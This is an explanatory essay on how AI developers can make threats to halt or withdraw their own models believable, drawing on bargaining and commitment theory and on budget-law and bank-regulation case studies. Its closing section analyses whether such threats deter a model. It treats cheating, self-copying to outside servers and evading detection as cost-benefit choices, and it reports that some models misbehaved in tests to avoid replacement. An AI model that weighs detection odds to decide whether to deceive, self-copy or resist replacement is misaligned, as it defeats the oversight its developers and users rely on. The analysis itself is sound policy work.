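# How AI developers can bind themselves to carry out the responses they threaten

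## Why is it hard to believe a developer that threatens to halt its own AI?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the handful of companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2023, they and a number of rivals have published policies on what they will do if a model gains dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems on its own. These policies, called *frontier safety frameworks*, tie levels of AI capability to *safeguards*, meaning security measures, restrictions on use, and monitoring. Some frameworks also promise that the company will stop its own work if the safeguards are not ready.

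OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains an example of such a threat. It sets a High and a Critical level for three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the improvement of AI by AI. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human guidance. OpenAI wrote that if a model reached this level, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. For almost sixteen months, the threat concerned only a hypothetical model. Then, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical level, which the company disclosed eleven days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training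 for two weeks* (2026) noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to a pause at this point. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The halt is a *threatened response*, a costly action that a developer says it will take if a stated condition occurs. Other examples are withholding a release and withdrawing or retraining a model. The condition is the *trigger*, which here is a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that the framework names. The *required action* is what the developer has said it must do once the trigger occurs. A developer is *backing down* if the trigger occurs and it doesn't carry out the response, or if it rewrites the trigger or the required action to avoid the response. Rewriting has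 to count because a company that edits its policy the week before a model crosses the threshold has broken no rule but still hasn't done what it threatened.

Some threats are less definite than OpenAI's. Anthropic's chief executive wrote on 30 November 2026 that building AI safely is possible, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes the line alongside critics who want an outright ban. The trigger for stopping is a change of mind inside Anthropic, which nobody outside the company could observe.

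### Who is meant to believe the threat

The closest audience for a developer's threat to halt is its own staff. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for some responsible practice, according to Amodei, whom thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A recruit who joined for that reason and believes the company would halt will stay, and will also work differently. An engineer who expects missing safeguards to stop the project has a strong reason to finish them before the model reaches the threshold, while one who expects management to approve the model anyway can leave them for later.

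Investors who believed the threat would treat each approaching threshold as a possible interruption to growth, and would pay less for the shares or want more cash in reserve. Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, had warned them in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", a passage that Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* highlights. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking people to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. When Anthropic announced at the end of November that it had delayed its next model by at least six weeks, the shares rose about 7%. But a large index was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors believed.

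If a leading developer makes a credible threat to halt its own AI, a rival might slow down because the leader won't race past the danger line, or speed up because the leader is about to stop. In August 2026, the trade publication PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, which suggests that people readily expect rivals to speed up.

Governments have to decide whether to legislate, and the public has to decide whether to press them to. If the companies would stop on their own, a law forcing them to would add little. Few legislators who have looked at the matter seem to think the companies would. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei has also written that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

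The threat may also reach the AI model itself. A model that can work out which behavior would lead its developer to withdraw or retrain it might change that behavior, though whether such a threat can deter a model is a separate and harder question.

### The company decides twice

A threat to halt is easy to make but expensive to carry out, and the same company makes both decisions. When it announces the threat, no model is near the threshold, so it only has to publish a few pages of text, and it immediately gains goodwill from recruits and regulators. By the time a model crosses the threshold and halting becomes expensive, the company already has that goodwill and can reconsider.

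Suppose a company has promised to halt development for 60 days if a model crosses a certain threshold, and a model has just crossed it. The halt would cost the company $1,000 million, counting delayed sales, customers lost to a rival's newer model, and idle staff and rented computers. Carrying on could lead to an accident, followed by lawsuits, fines and lost customers. The company weights each of these by its likelihood and puts the harm it would itself bear at $300 million. It therefore carries on, because it expects to lose $700 million less than if it kept its promise.

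The promise can be hard to believe even if the managers meant it when they wrote it. Anyone who can estimate the two figures can compare them on the day of the announcement, and will expect the company to carry on despite its promise. A job applicant, a rival or a minister who has made the comparison will behave much as if the company had promised nothing.

The $300 million covers only the company's own losses. OpenAI's framework is meant for much larger harms: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most of that loss would fall on people who own no part of the company and whom no court could fully compensate. Their losses may be far larger than the cost of the halt and still be left out of the calculation.

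The $1,000 million figure is invented but hardly extravagant. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. That is roughly $11 billion for every 60 days, and the imaginary halt would cost about one-eleventh of that. Existing models would stay on sale during a halt in development, so the loss would come afterwards, when the next model arrived late. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors that usage, and therefore revenue, depends on new models, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases comes with being at the frontier.

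Much of the cost of halting also depends on what rivals do. If they all halted for the same 60 days, customers would have no newer model to switch to. For this reason, AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' commitments, suggests that when a measure is costly and useless for one company alone, the company should commit to it on the condition that the others give assurances of doing the same. Without such assurances, developers face pressure toward what *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives.

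The company also largely decides whether the trigger has occurred. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The evidence leaves room for judgment. OpenAI said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold, and Anthropic has warned investors that the possibility that its models can tell when they are being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. A company that wanted to avoid a halt could call the results inconclusive, and an outsider could hardly tell whether its doubt was honest.

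Even a real halt can be hard to confirm. Anthropic says it postponed a training run, but Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company saw the original start date. The same writer accepts that something was probably postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

The arithmetic may be too cynical, because companies sometimes accept losses that it would not predict. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead, and that it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. OpenAI reports that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If managers care about strangers as well as shareholders, the true cost of carrying on is more than $300 million. It may be more than $1,000 million, in which case the company would halt.

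Outsiders cannot see which figure the managers are using. A company that would halt has the same reasons to publish the promise as one that never would, so publication does not tell them apart. Thezvi grants that Anthropic sometimes, though not always, does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but finds no explanation of why Amodei would notice that safe AI had become impossible and then stop. Some of the analysts whom Wang and Soni cite go further and say that no leading developer would slow down if doing so risked giving rivals an advantage. That claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's brief pause in August, but it is much harder to dismiss if it is limited to long halts that rivals do not join.

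### If-then commitments

The promises in the frameworks grew out of an idea that took shape in 2023. The newsletter Transformer credits the idea to METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models), Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and the UK government, among others. Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the early version, set out the general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He called it an *if-then commitment*, a term he took from an earlier paper: if an AI model has capability X, then protective measures Y must be in place, and the developer will if necessary delay deployment or development until they are.

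In Karnofsky's worked example, the "if" is that a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

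In practice, the delay has to start before the model is dangerous, because testing takes time and training continues during the tests. Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, therefore called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). It aimed to set the warning threshold low enough that effective compute would have to grow another sixfold before the model became dangerous.

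If-then commitments were attractive partly for political reasons. People who thought a model that would trigger the commitment was imminent could expect real safeguards soon, and people who thought it a fantasy could expect to pay for little beyond some tests, so both could sign. The commitment also gave a company a schedule to work to. Anthropic said that several of its teams had greatly increased hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting the next level of safeguards in time. But the commitments are easy to doubt because a skeptic who signs expecting never to have to act has given no thought to paying for the safeguards.

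The idea still spread quickly. OpenAI followed Anthropic in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so soon after. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set their own risk thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies also acknowledged that their approaches might "evolve in the future", as ITPro reported in *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. That December, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six capabilities that might deserve such commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats such commitments as a key part of the frameworks.

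Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to hold for long. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, he warns against counting on them to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and looks to outside auditors and eventually regulation. He also recommends that early commitments contain an *escape clause*, which lets the developer relax them in stated circumstances, here when someone who has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model. This is reasonable, because a careful developer that stops alone may give the lead to a careless one. But the clause also makes it harder to predict whether the developer will halt, because outsiders must guess whether the exception will apply.

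Nothing in the if-then form makes the company act when the time comes. A *precommitment device* is meant to do that, as an arrangement made in advance that makes it harder or more costly not to carry out a threatened response. In the invented case, a device would have to close the $700 million gap between halting and continuing, or take the choice away from the company.

Developers and governments can make a threat to halt more believable in four ways. The first is the framework itself, which sets written thresholds with required actions and at least gives others a text to hold the company to. The second is a *tripwire*, a trigger tied to a halt that happens by default unless someone intervenes. (Karnofsky uses the word more loosely, for any capability that should set off the "then" in an if-then commitment, even if a manager still has to order the delay.) Third, a company or a legislature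 can give *halt power*, the authority to stop a training run, a release or a deployment, to a board or an outside authority that does not stand to lose the $1,000 million. Fourth, a company can make its promise so public that breaking it brings an *audience cost*, the loss a party suffers because others see it back down.

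## What can make a costly threat believable?

A developer that threatens to halt has the same difficulty as a union that threatens a long strike, because both would rather not go through with it. Much of the theory comes from cases like the union's. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that a negotiator can win by giving up freedom of choice, as long as the other side can see this. He recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he saw the idea at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which was reissued with a new preface (Schelling, 1980).

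His simplest example is a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. If the buyer claims a limit of $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe it, since the buyer would still gain $2,000 by paying $18,000. Now suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Buying at $18,000 would leave the buyer $3,000 worse off than walking away. The limit is now real, so a seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale accepts it.

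One weakness of the bet, as Schelling points out, is that the seller can find the third person and offer them a modest sum to release the buyer. Such a contract only moves the negotiation to somebody else, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or less willing to concede. The problem would be acute for an AI developer that promised to pay one of its investors a fine for skipping a halt, because the investor would also profit from skipping it and would probably waive the fine.

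Some arrangements leave nobody with the power to give in. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults, and police officers who write a driver's license number on a numbered, unerasable ticket before speaking to the driver. The officer then can't change the ticket, whatever the driver threatens or pleads.

Schelling treats threats as a harder case than prices, because the person making a threat often "has no incentive to carry it out either before the event or after". Committing to carry it out is still worthwhile, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. But an AI developer's threat can't prevent everything that would trigger it. Fear of a halt may get engineers to finish the safeguards sooner, but it doesn't stop a model in training from becoming able to break into hardened computer systems. Even a developer whose threat everyone believes must therefore expect to bear the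 losses from a halt now and then.

### What backing down has to cost

In the invented case of the 60-day halt, the cost of the response, C, is $1,000 million, and the harm the company would itself bear by not acting, h, is $300 million. Let B be the penalty for backing down, such as fines, resignations and lost trust, and let q be the chance that others recognize the backing down for what it is. The company acts if

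C ≤ h + qB

The left side is what the halt costs, and the right side is what the company expects to lose by carrying on. The penalty B must therefore be at least (C − h)/q, which here is $700 million divided by q. If recognition is certain, $700 million is enough. The penalty must reach $1,400 million at q = 0.5 and $3,500 million at q = 0.2, which is three and a half times the cost of the halt.

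The probability of punishment, q, can easily be low because several things have to go right before anyone is punished. Outsiders must learn what the tests found, the policy's wording must clearly cover that finding, and the company must not have already changed the wording on a plausible pretext. If each of these has a probability of 0.8, given the ones before it, q is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. If vague wording and easy amendment reduce the last two probabilities to 0.5 each, q falls to 0.2. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how two ordinary drafting choices can more than double the penalty needed to make a promise believable.

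Schelling pointed out that vagueness makes a threat less believable. If someone threatens to punish an act that goes beyond a certain limit, and nobody has defined the limit objectively, both sides will want to agree when the time comes that it hasn't been crossed. He gives a case from 1950, when the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced larger allotments of aid for countries with sound policies and smaller ones for the rest. Because the agency had not fixed the base figures from which it would add or subtract, nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone, and the announcement was hard to take seriously.

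If a company can amend its safety policy, it has a way to excuse backing down from a threat. Schelling observes that a party about to concede wants an excuse, preferably "a rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment", and a company can present a revised policy as a lesson learned. The company may even be sincere. Outsiders then have to judge its motive, whereas with a fixed policy they would only have to compare what it promised with what it did.

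Schelling also advised cutting a large threat into small ones. Suppose the company replaced its single halt with ten successive delays, each costing $100 million and avoiding $30 million of harm. At q = 0.5, each delay would need a penalty of only $140 million behind it. The company would also have nine more occasions when a reputation for keeping its word was useful, and outsiders could watch the early ones. Schelling warned that both the offense and the punishment must be things that can be divided, and a model that is dangerous on the day it finishes training may not allow for ten small steps.

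### Plans that stop being best

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why even honest and competent planners abandon their plans. One of its examples is a flood plain where the best outcome is that nobody builds. But if people do build there, the government's best response is to protect them with dams and levees. People can work this out in advance, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

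The announcement "we will not build dams" was the best plan at the start and stopped being the best once the houses stood. Economists call this *time inconsistency*. Kydland and Prescott locate it in one missing term. Let S be the welfare of society, π₂ the government's later policy, and x₁ and x₂ people's earlier and later choices, which respond to policy according to the functions X₁ and X₂. A planner choosing π₂ at the outset takes account of

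(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

The factor in front measures how much the expected policy changes people's early choices. The bracket measures the value of that change, both directly and through its effect on later choices. A government that decides afresh in the later period ignores the whole term because people have already made their early choices. Ignoring it is harmless only if expectations don't affect early choices or if those choices don't matter.

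For an AI developer, x₁ includes the engineers' early work on safeguards, which goes faster if they expect a halt. Once the model has crossed the threshold, halting can't change how the engineers spent the previous year. A manager who considers only the situation on that day will therefore overlook the main benefit of the threat, which is the earlier work it encouraged.

Kydland and Prescott conclude that policymakers should follow rules, though not because policymakers are "stupid or evil". They say the rules should be simple enough that everyone notices a departure, which would raise q, and that changing them should be slow and difficult except in emergencies. They suggest that Congress might legislate rules for taxes and money that take effect only after two years. Several generations of AI models would pass in that time, so a developer would need a shorter delay, but even a few months'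 notice would prevent it from rewriting a rule as soon as following it begins to hurt.

### Letting someone else decide

A rule rigid enough to be believed will sometimes be wrong. Central banks face this problem constantly, because a government that promises low inflation is later tempted to allow more of it to create jobs. *Monetary Policy without Commitment* (Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues) finds, in a recent model, that the loss from a central bank's inability to commit is large. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposes a remedy that needs no fixed rule, which is to appoint a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. The banker is free to choose every time and keeps inflation low because they want to.

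In the example, the remedy changes the C and h that enter the comparison but leaves B the same. Suppose that carrying on would also impose $900 million of expected harm on people outside the company. Managers who answer to shareholders ignore that harm. A board whose members count it in full compares $1,000 million with $1,200 million and orders the halt, even if nobody would have punished it for carrying on. A regulator might be even more willing to order the halt, since it doesn't bear any of the $1,000 million.

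Rogoff cautioned that a central banker who cares too much about inflation will let employment swing wildly after a large supply shock, so the banker should ideally give inflation a large but finite weight. The equivalent for AI is an overseer who halts everything at each ambiguous test result, and the developer's owners will look for a way to remove such an overseer.

The economist Susanne Lohmann modeled that possibility in 1992. In her model, the government appoints a strict central banker but can override the banker if it accepts a known penalty. The penalty is worth accepting only in an extreme crisis, and the banker, who can foresee this, gives way when one occurs. Suppose overruling the board would cost the owners $800 million in lawsuits and departures. They would leave the 60-day halt in place, because ending it would save them only $700 million. If an emergency raised the cost of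 the halt to $3 billion, they would overrule the board and restart.

A commitment can survive an escape clause like this if the override costs enough. If it cost only $500 million, the owners would pay to end even the ordinary halt, and if it were free, the board would only be giving advice. Doubt can also weaken a commitment, as it does with currency pegs. If traders expect a government to use its right to devalue, they sell the currency, which makes the peg more expensive to defend and devaluation more likely. Widespread doubt about a developer's halt could reinforce itself in a similar way, for instance if customers began signing with a rival before the halt started.

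### Tied hands and money already spent

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways leaders make threats believable, which he called *tying hands* and *sinking costs*. Leaders tie their hands by creating a penalty they will face only if they back down, such as the anger of voters. They sink costs by spending money at the outset, such as on moving troops, that they lose whether or not they back down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely.

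Tying hands gives the company a new reason to halt by raising B. Money already spent does not, because it appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. It can only serve as evidence that the company means to halt, since a company that never meant to would have been less willing to spend it.

Real spending rarely does nothing but sink costs. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that mobilizing an army costs money and also makes victory more likely, so it both sinks costs and ties hands. Once the model allows for both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. Early spending on AI safeguards has a similar double effect. Suppose the company spends $200 million on security before its model is dangerous and thereby shortens the eventual halt from 60 days to 20. The $200 million is spent whether or not the company halts, but C falls from $1,000 million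 to about $333 million. The gap between halting and carrying on shrinks to $33 million, a reduction few public promises could match, and at q = 0.2 a penalty of about $170 million would close it.

Whether anyone ties their hands in practice is disputed. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states avoid doing so when the commitment is to go to war, because they fear having to fight the wrong one. They prefer sunk costs, which leave them free to stay out. According to Reiter, every alliance signed since 1945 contains flexible language, and none has been clearly violated once that language is taken into account. This record is less reassuring than it sounds, because a treaty that permits almost any conduct has a low q and is very hard to break.

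Reiter confines the argument to war and expects people to bind themselves more readily where mistakes do less harm. An unnecessary halt would lose a developer money but wouldn't destroy cities, so developers ought to be more willing than states to tie their hands. They will still be tempted to leave themselves room in their frameworks, as states do in treaties. A survey experiment by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that Israeli legislators responded to both of Fearon's methods, tying hands and sinking costs. A developer that wants to be believed and keep its options open therefore has some reason to spend money early and make only vague promises.

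### Five tests for a commitment

The four devices that developers and governments have tried act on different parts of the inequality.

| Device | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written framework | Raises q, because others can compare conduct with a text | The text is vague, or the company rewrites it |
| Tripwire | Raises q, because carrying on takes a deliberate override. If no override exists, the company has no decision left to make | Somebody can quietly reset it |
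| Halt power for a board or outside authority | Replaces the company's C and h with those of the new decision-maker | The company can replace the decision-maker or control what it learns |
| Public promise | Raises B, because more people will punish a breach | Nobody notices, or nobody minds |

A framework with no audience does little, since a high q multiplied by a small B is still small. A famous promise with no clear text has the opposite defect. The devices therefore depend on one another, and five features decide most of what each can achieve:

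1. **How clear is the trigger?** Two informed strangers with the same test results should agree on whether it has occurred. Wherever they could honestly differ, so can the company.
2. **How specific is the required action?** "Stop training for 60 days" can be checked against a calendar. "Take appropriate measures" is compatible with nearly anything.
3. **Who decides?** The answer has to cover both the person who judges whether the trigger has occurred and the one who orders the response, and how much of C each of them bears.
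4. **How easily can the rule be changed?** It matters whose agreement a change requires, how long it takes, and whether it can apply to a model that is already close to the threshold.
5. **Can outsiders see a breach?** They need to know the test result as well as the response. Schelling made the point about reputation generally: if either the initial position or the final outcome is secret, one cannot stake a reputation on it.

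The tests don't measure whether the threatened response is wise. A clear, rigid and public rule can bind a company to do something useless, and both of the following cases are partly examples of this.

### The automatic budget cuts of 1985

In the mid-1980s the United States was running annual deficits of around $200 billion, and Congress did not trust itself to reduce them. In December 1985 it passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991. If official forecasts put the coming deficit more than $10 billion above that maximum, the president had to order automatic cuts, half from defense and half from other programs. Social Security and several other programs were exempt. The cuts were designed to be crude so that Congress would prefer to agree on its own budget.

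On paper the act does well on the first two tests. The trigger was a dollar figure, and the law contained formulas for the cuts. The deficits that followed, in billions of dollars, were these:

| Fiscal year | Original target | Target after 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
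| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The first cuts, of $11.7 billion, took effect in March 1986. That July the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* that the Comptroller General could not determine the size of the cuts, because Congress had the power to remove him. Congress restored the mechanism in 1987 by giving the job to the president's budget office. The same law raised the deficit target for 1988 by a third and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993. Later that year a budget agreement canceled cuts of $23 billion. In 1989 Congress let cuts of $16 billion begin and then reduced them by more than half.

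By the summer of 1990, forecasts implied cuts of about $85 billion, roughly a third of the spending still subject to them. That November, Congress and President George H. W. Bush replaced the system with limits on annual appropriations and a requirement to pay for new tax cuts and benefits. The required cuts had grown sevenfold since 1986, which greatly raised C in the inequality. Nothing had been done to raise qB, and changing the law still took only an ordinary bill. Legislators could also present the change as a reform, with some justification, because the new rules applied to decisions Congress controlled, while the old targets had penalized Congress for recessions.

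The trigger was precise but also flawed, because it depended on a forecast at the start of the year and the law didn't require further cuts if the forecast proved wrong. This allowed the 1990 deficit to reach more than twice its target. Optimistic growth assumptions helped to meet the test, as did moving a military payday into the previous fiscal year.

The act's threat of automatic cuts may have restrained spending. The deficit fell by about $70 billion in 1987, although a temporary surge in tax revenue accounts for part of the fall. Even large automatic cuts can take effect. In March 2013 a later law, the Budget Control Act of 2011, set off cuts of $85 billion because the two parties couldn't agree on a replacement. A rule is easy to amend only when those who must consent want the same thing. This should worry anyone relying on an AI company's framework, because management can usually change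 it without an opponent's consent.

### Mandatory intervention in failing banks

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, American regulators often let insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many lost still more, and the crisis eventually cost taxpayers about $124 billion. A regulator who has promised to close weak banks faces the same problem as the government on the flood plain, because closing any particular bank is painful when the time comes. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* uses bank regulation as one of its three examples of this problem.

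Congress responded in December 1991 with a system called *prompt corrective action*, which took effect a year later. It sorts banks by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund do. A bank whose capital falls below 8% of its assets, weighted for risk, must submit a plan to restore it, normally within 45 days, and faces limits on growth and dividends. The restrictions tighten below 6%. If tangible equity, a stricter measure of capital, drops to 2% of total assets, the regulator generally has 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator. The regulator can take another course only if it documents why that would be better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees.

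This design passes more of the five tests than the budget law did. The person who decides doesn't own the bank, neither the bank nor its regulator can rewrite the statute, and an exception leaves a written record. The law also required an inspector general to investigate whenever a failure caused the fund a material loss, and to report on how the regulator had applied the rules, so a regulator who delayed could expect to be found out.

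The financial crisis of 2008 tested the system on hundreds of banks. In a joint evaluation in 2011, the inspectors general of the FDIC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve found that regulators had generally applied the rules as intended and closed critically weak banks promptly, so the commitment largely held. It did much less to protect the insurance fund, which had a deficit of $20.9 billion at the end of 2009. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2011 that every bank that had gone through the process for lack of capital and then failed had caused the fund a loss. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had skipped the process. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that intervention was useless, but it shows no sign of the savings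 Congress had hoped for.

The main problem was that reported capital lags behind a bank's losses. A bank reports its capital quarterly and may recognize a bad loan long after making it, so much of the money is gone by the time the ratio falls below the threshold. In an extreme case, Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized in March 2023 when depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day. The authorities closed it the next morning, before the mandatory steps had begun.

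In 2011 the GAO suggested that regulators consider earlier triggers, such as poor loan quality or heavy concentration in one kind of lending, and it returned to the subject after the bank failures of 2023. Earlier triggers would leave more time to act, but banks could dispute them more easily. For example, a bank can defend a concentration of property loans as expertise, whereas it has no comparable defense for a capital ratio of 2%. AI developers face the same tradeoff when they decide how far below the danger level to set a capability threshold.

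## Can a developer's threat deter the AI model itself?

A bank's managers have a reason to be careful because they know the capital rules and could lose their jobs if the regulator closes the bank. An AI model might respond to its developer's threats in the same way. If the developer says it will withdraw or retrain any model that deceives users, a model that knows this might stay honest to avoid the penalty.

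The standard theory of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. In Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, a person commits an offense if they expect more from it than from spending their time in other ways. Becker writes the expected value of the offense as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offense, p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is the value the person puts on each sum. For someone indifferent to risk, the offense is worth committing if its gain, g, exceeds p × f.

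Suppose a model can gain 10 by cheating on a task, in whatever units measure progress toward its goals. The developer has a 2% chance of catching it, and the penalty is 1,000. The expected penalty is 20, so cheating doesn't pay. But this assumes that the developer always imposes the penalty. If it does so only with probability c, cheating pays when

g > p × c × f

At c = 0.1 the expected penalty is only 2, so the threat no longer deters. A much milder penalty of 600 does deter if the developer imposes it every time, because the expected penalty is then 12.

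How believable a threat is depends on whether the developer would lose more by carrying it out or by backing down. Withdrawing a model that earns billions of dollars is expensive, so the threat of withdrawal is least believable for the most successful models. Retraining usually costs much less, which makes it a milder but more believable threat.

Human courts have a similar problem with severe penalties. Becker noted that English law once prescribed death for many lesser crimes but seldom carried it out, and that juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very high. *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (Andreoni, 1991) argues that where conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, raising the penalty lowers the chance of conviction, so setting the maximum penalty for every crime may encourage crime. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*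 (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which people were less likely to punish a suspect when the fine was large and the evidence uncertain. A developer deciding whether to withdraw a profitable model will often be in that position, because a false answer may be a lie or an honest mistake.

### When every offense brings the maximum penalty

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974, first published 1970) pointed out that a penalty for a small offense can be too harsh. If the law executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, an attacker has no reason to stop short of murder. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Stigler used the term *marginal deterrence* for the extra discouragement that the worse offense needs.

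Suppose a developer always deletes a model it catches doing anything wrong, and deletion is a penalty of 1,000 to the model. If the developer detects 2% of offenses, the expected penalty is 20. That deters the model from cheating to gain 10, but not from copying itself to an outside server to gain 100. The developer would do better to reserve deletion for self-copying and look harder for it. A detection rate of 15% would raise the expected penalty to 150. Cheating needs a lighter penalty, so that a model that has already cheated still has a reason not to copy itself.

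Repeating an offense raises the chance of being caught at least once. If each offense has a probability p of being caught, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ after n offenses, or about 64% after fifty when p is 2%. Stigler concluded that criminals have an incentive to attempt a few large crimes rather than many small ones. A model that reasoned this way would avoid the frequent small lies from which a developer could learn the most about it.

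Punishing the innocent weakens deterrence too, because good behavior then offers less protection. Developers do something similar when they retire even well-behaved models to make room for newer ones. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that a company will want to replace an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40% as soon as it can have one with 80% overlap. An AI that expects to be replaced anyway loses nothing more if the company shuts it down for misbehaving. In the formula, f has to be the difference between what happens to a model that the developer catches and what would have happened to it anyway, which may be close to zero.

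### What would have to be true of the model

A threat can deter a model only if the model has information about it. Developers train models on text collected before a certain date, so a policy announced later reaches a model only through its instructions, further training, or material it retrieves online.

The model must also be inclined to avoid the threatened outcome. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI agents don't by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds that most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about themselves, and that any continuity usually comes from the software around them. These objections are weaker if a model has a long-term goal, because shutdown or retraining would interfere with that goal even if the model didn't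 value its own existence. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), some Claude models have misbehaved in tests to avoid being replaced.

Making the model believe the threat is harder. Developers routinely test models in invented situations and control most of what a model reads, so a model could reasonably take the threat for another test. If it decided the threat was not a test, it could estimate c from the developer's commercial interests and from published accounts of how developers treated earlier models that misbehaved. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) suggests that developers may be reluctant to build in sanctions that cost them business, and that people may be unable to disable agents far more capable than themselves.

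Finally, the penalty has to fall on something the model identifies with. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection and enlists agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI calls about unauthorized use of a defense contractor's network, but some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can tell which AI was responsible. A sanction that falls on a different AI won't deter the one that acted. Even with a single model, it is unclear whether the developer should threaten the weights, one running copy, or a larger system of many copies. The threat of retraining next month would not deter a copy that cared only about its current conversation.

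### Training works without a threat

Training can improve a model's behavior even if none of these conditions holds. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more common. This can work even if the model has no information about the scores and no aversion to low ones.

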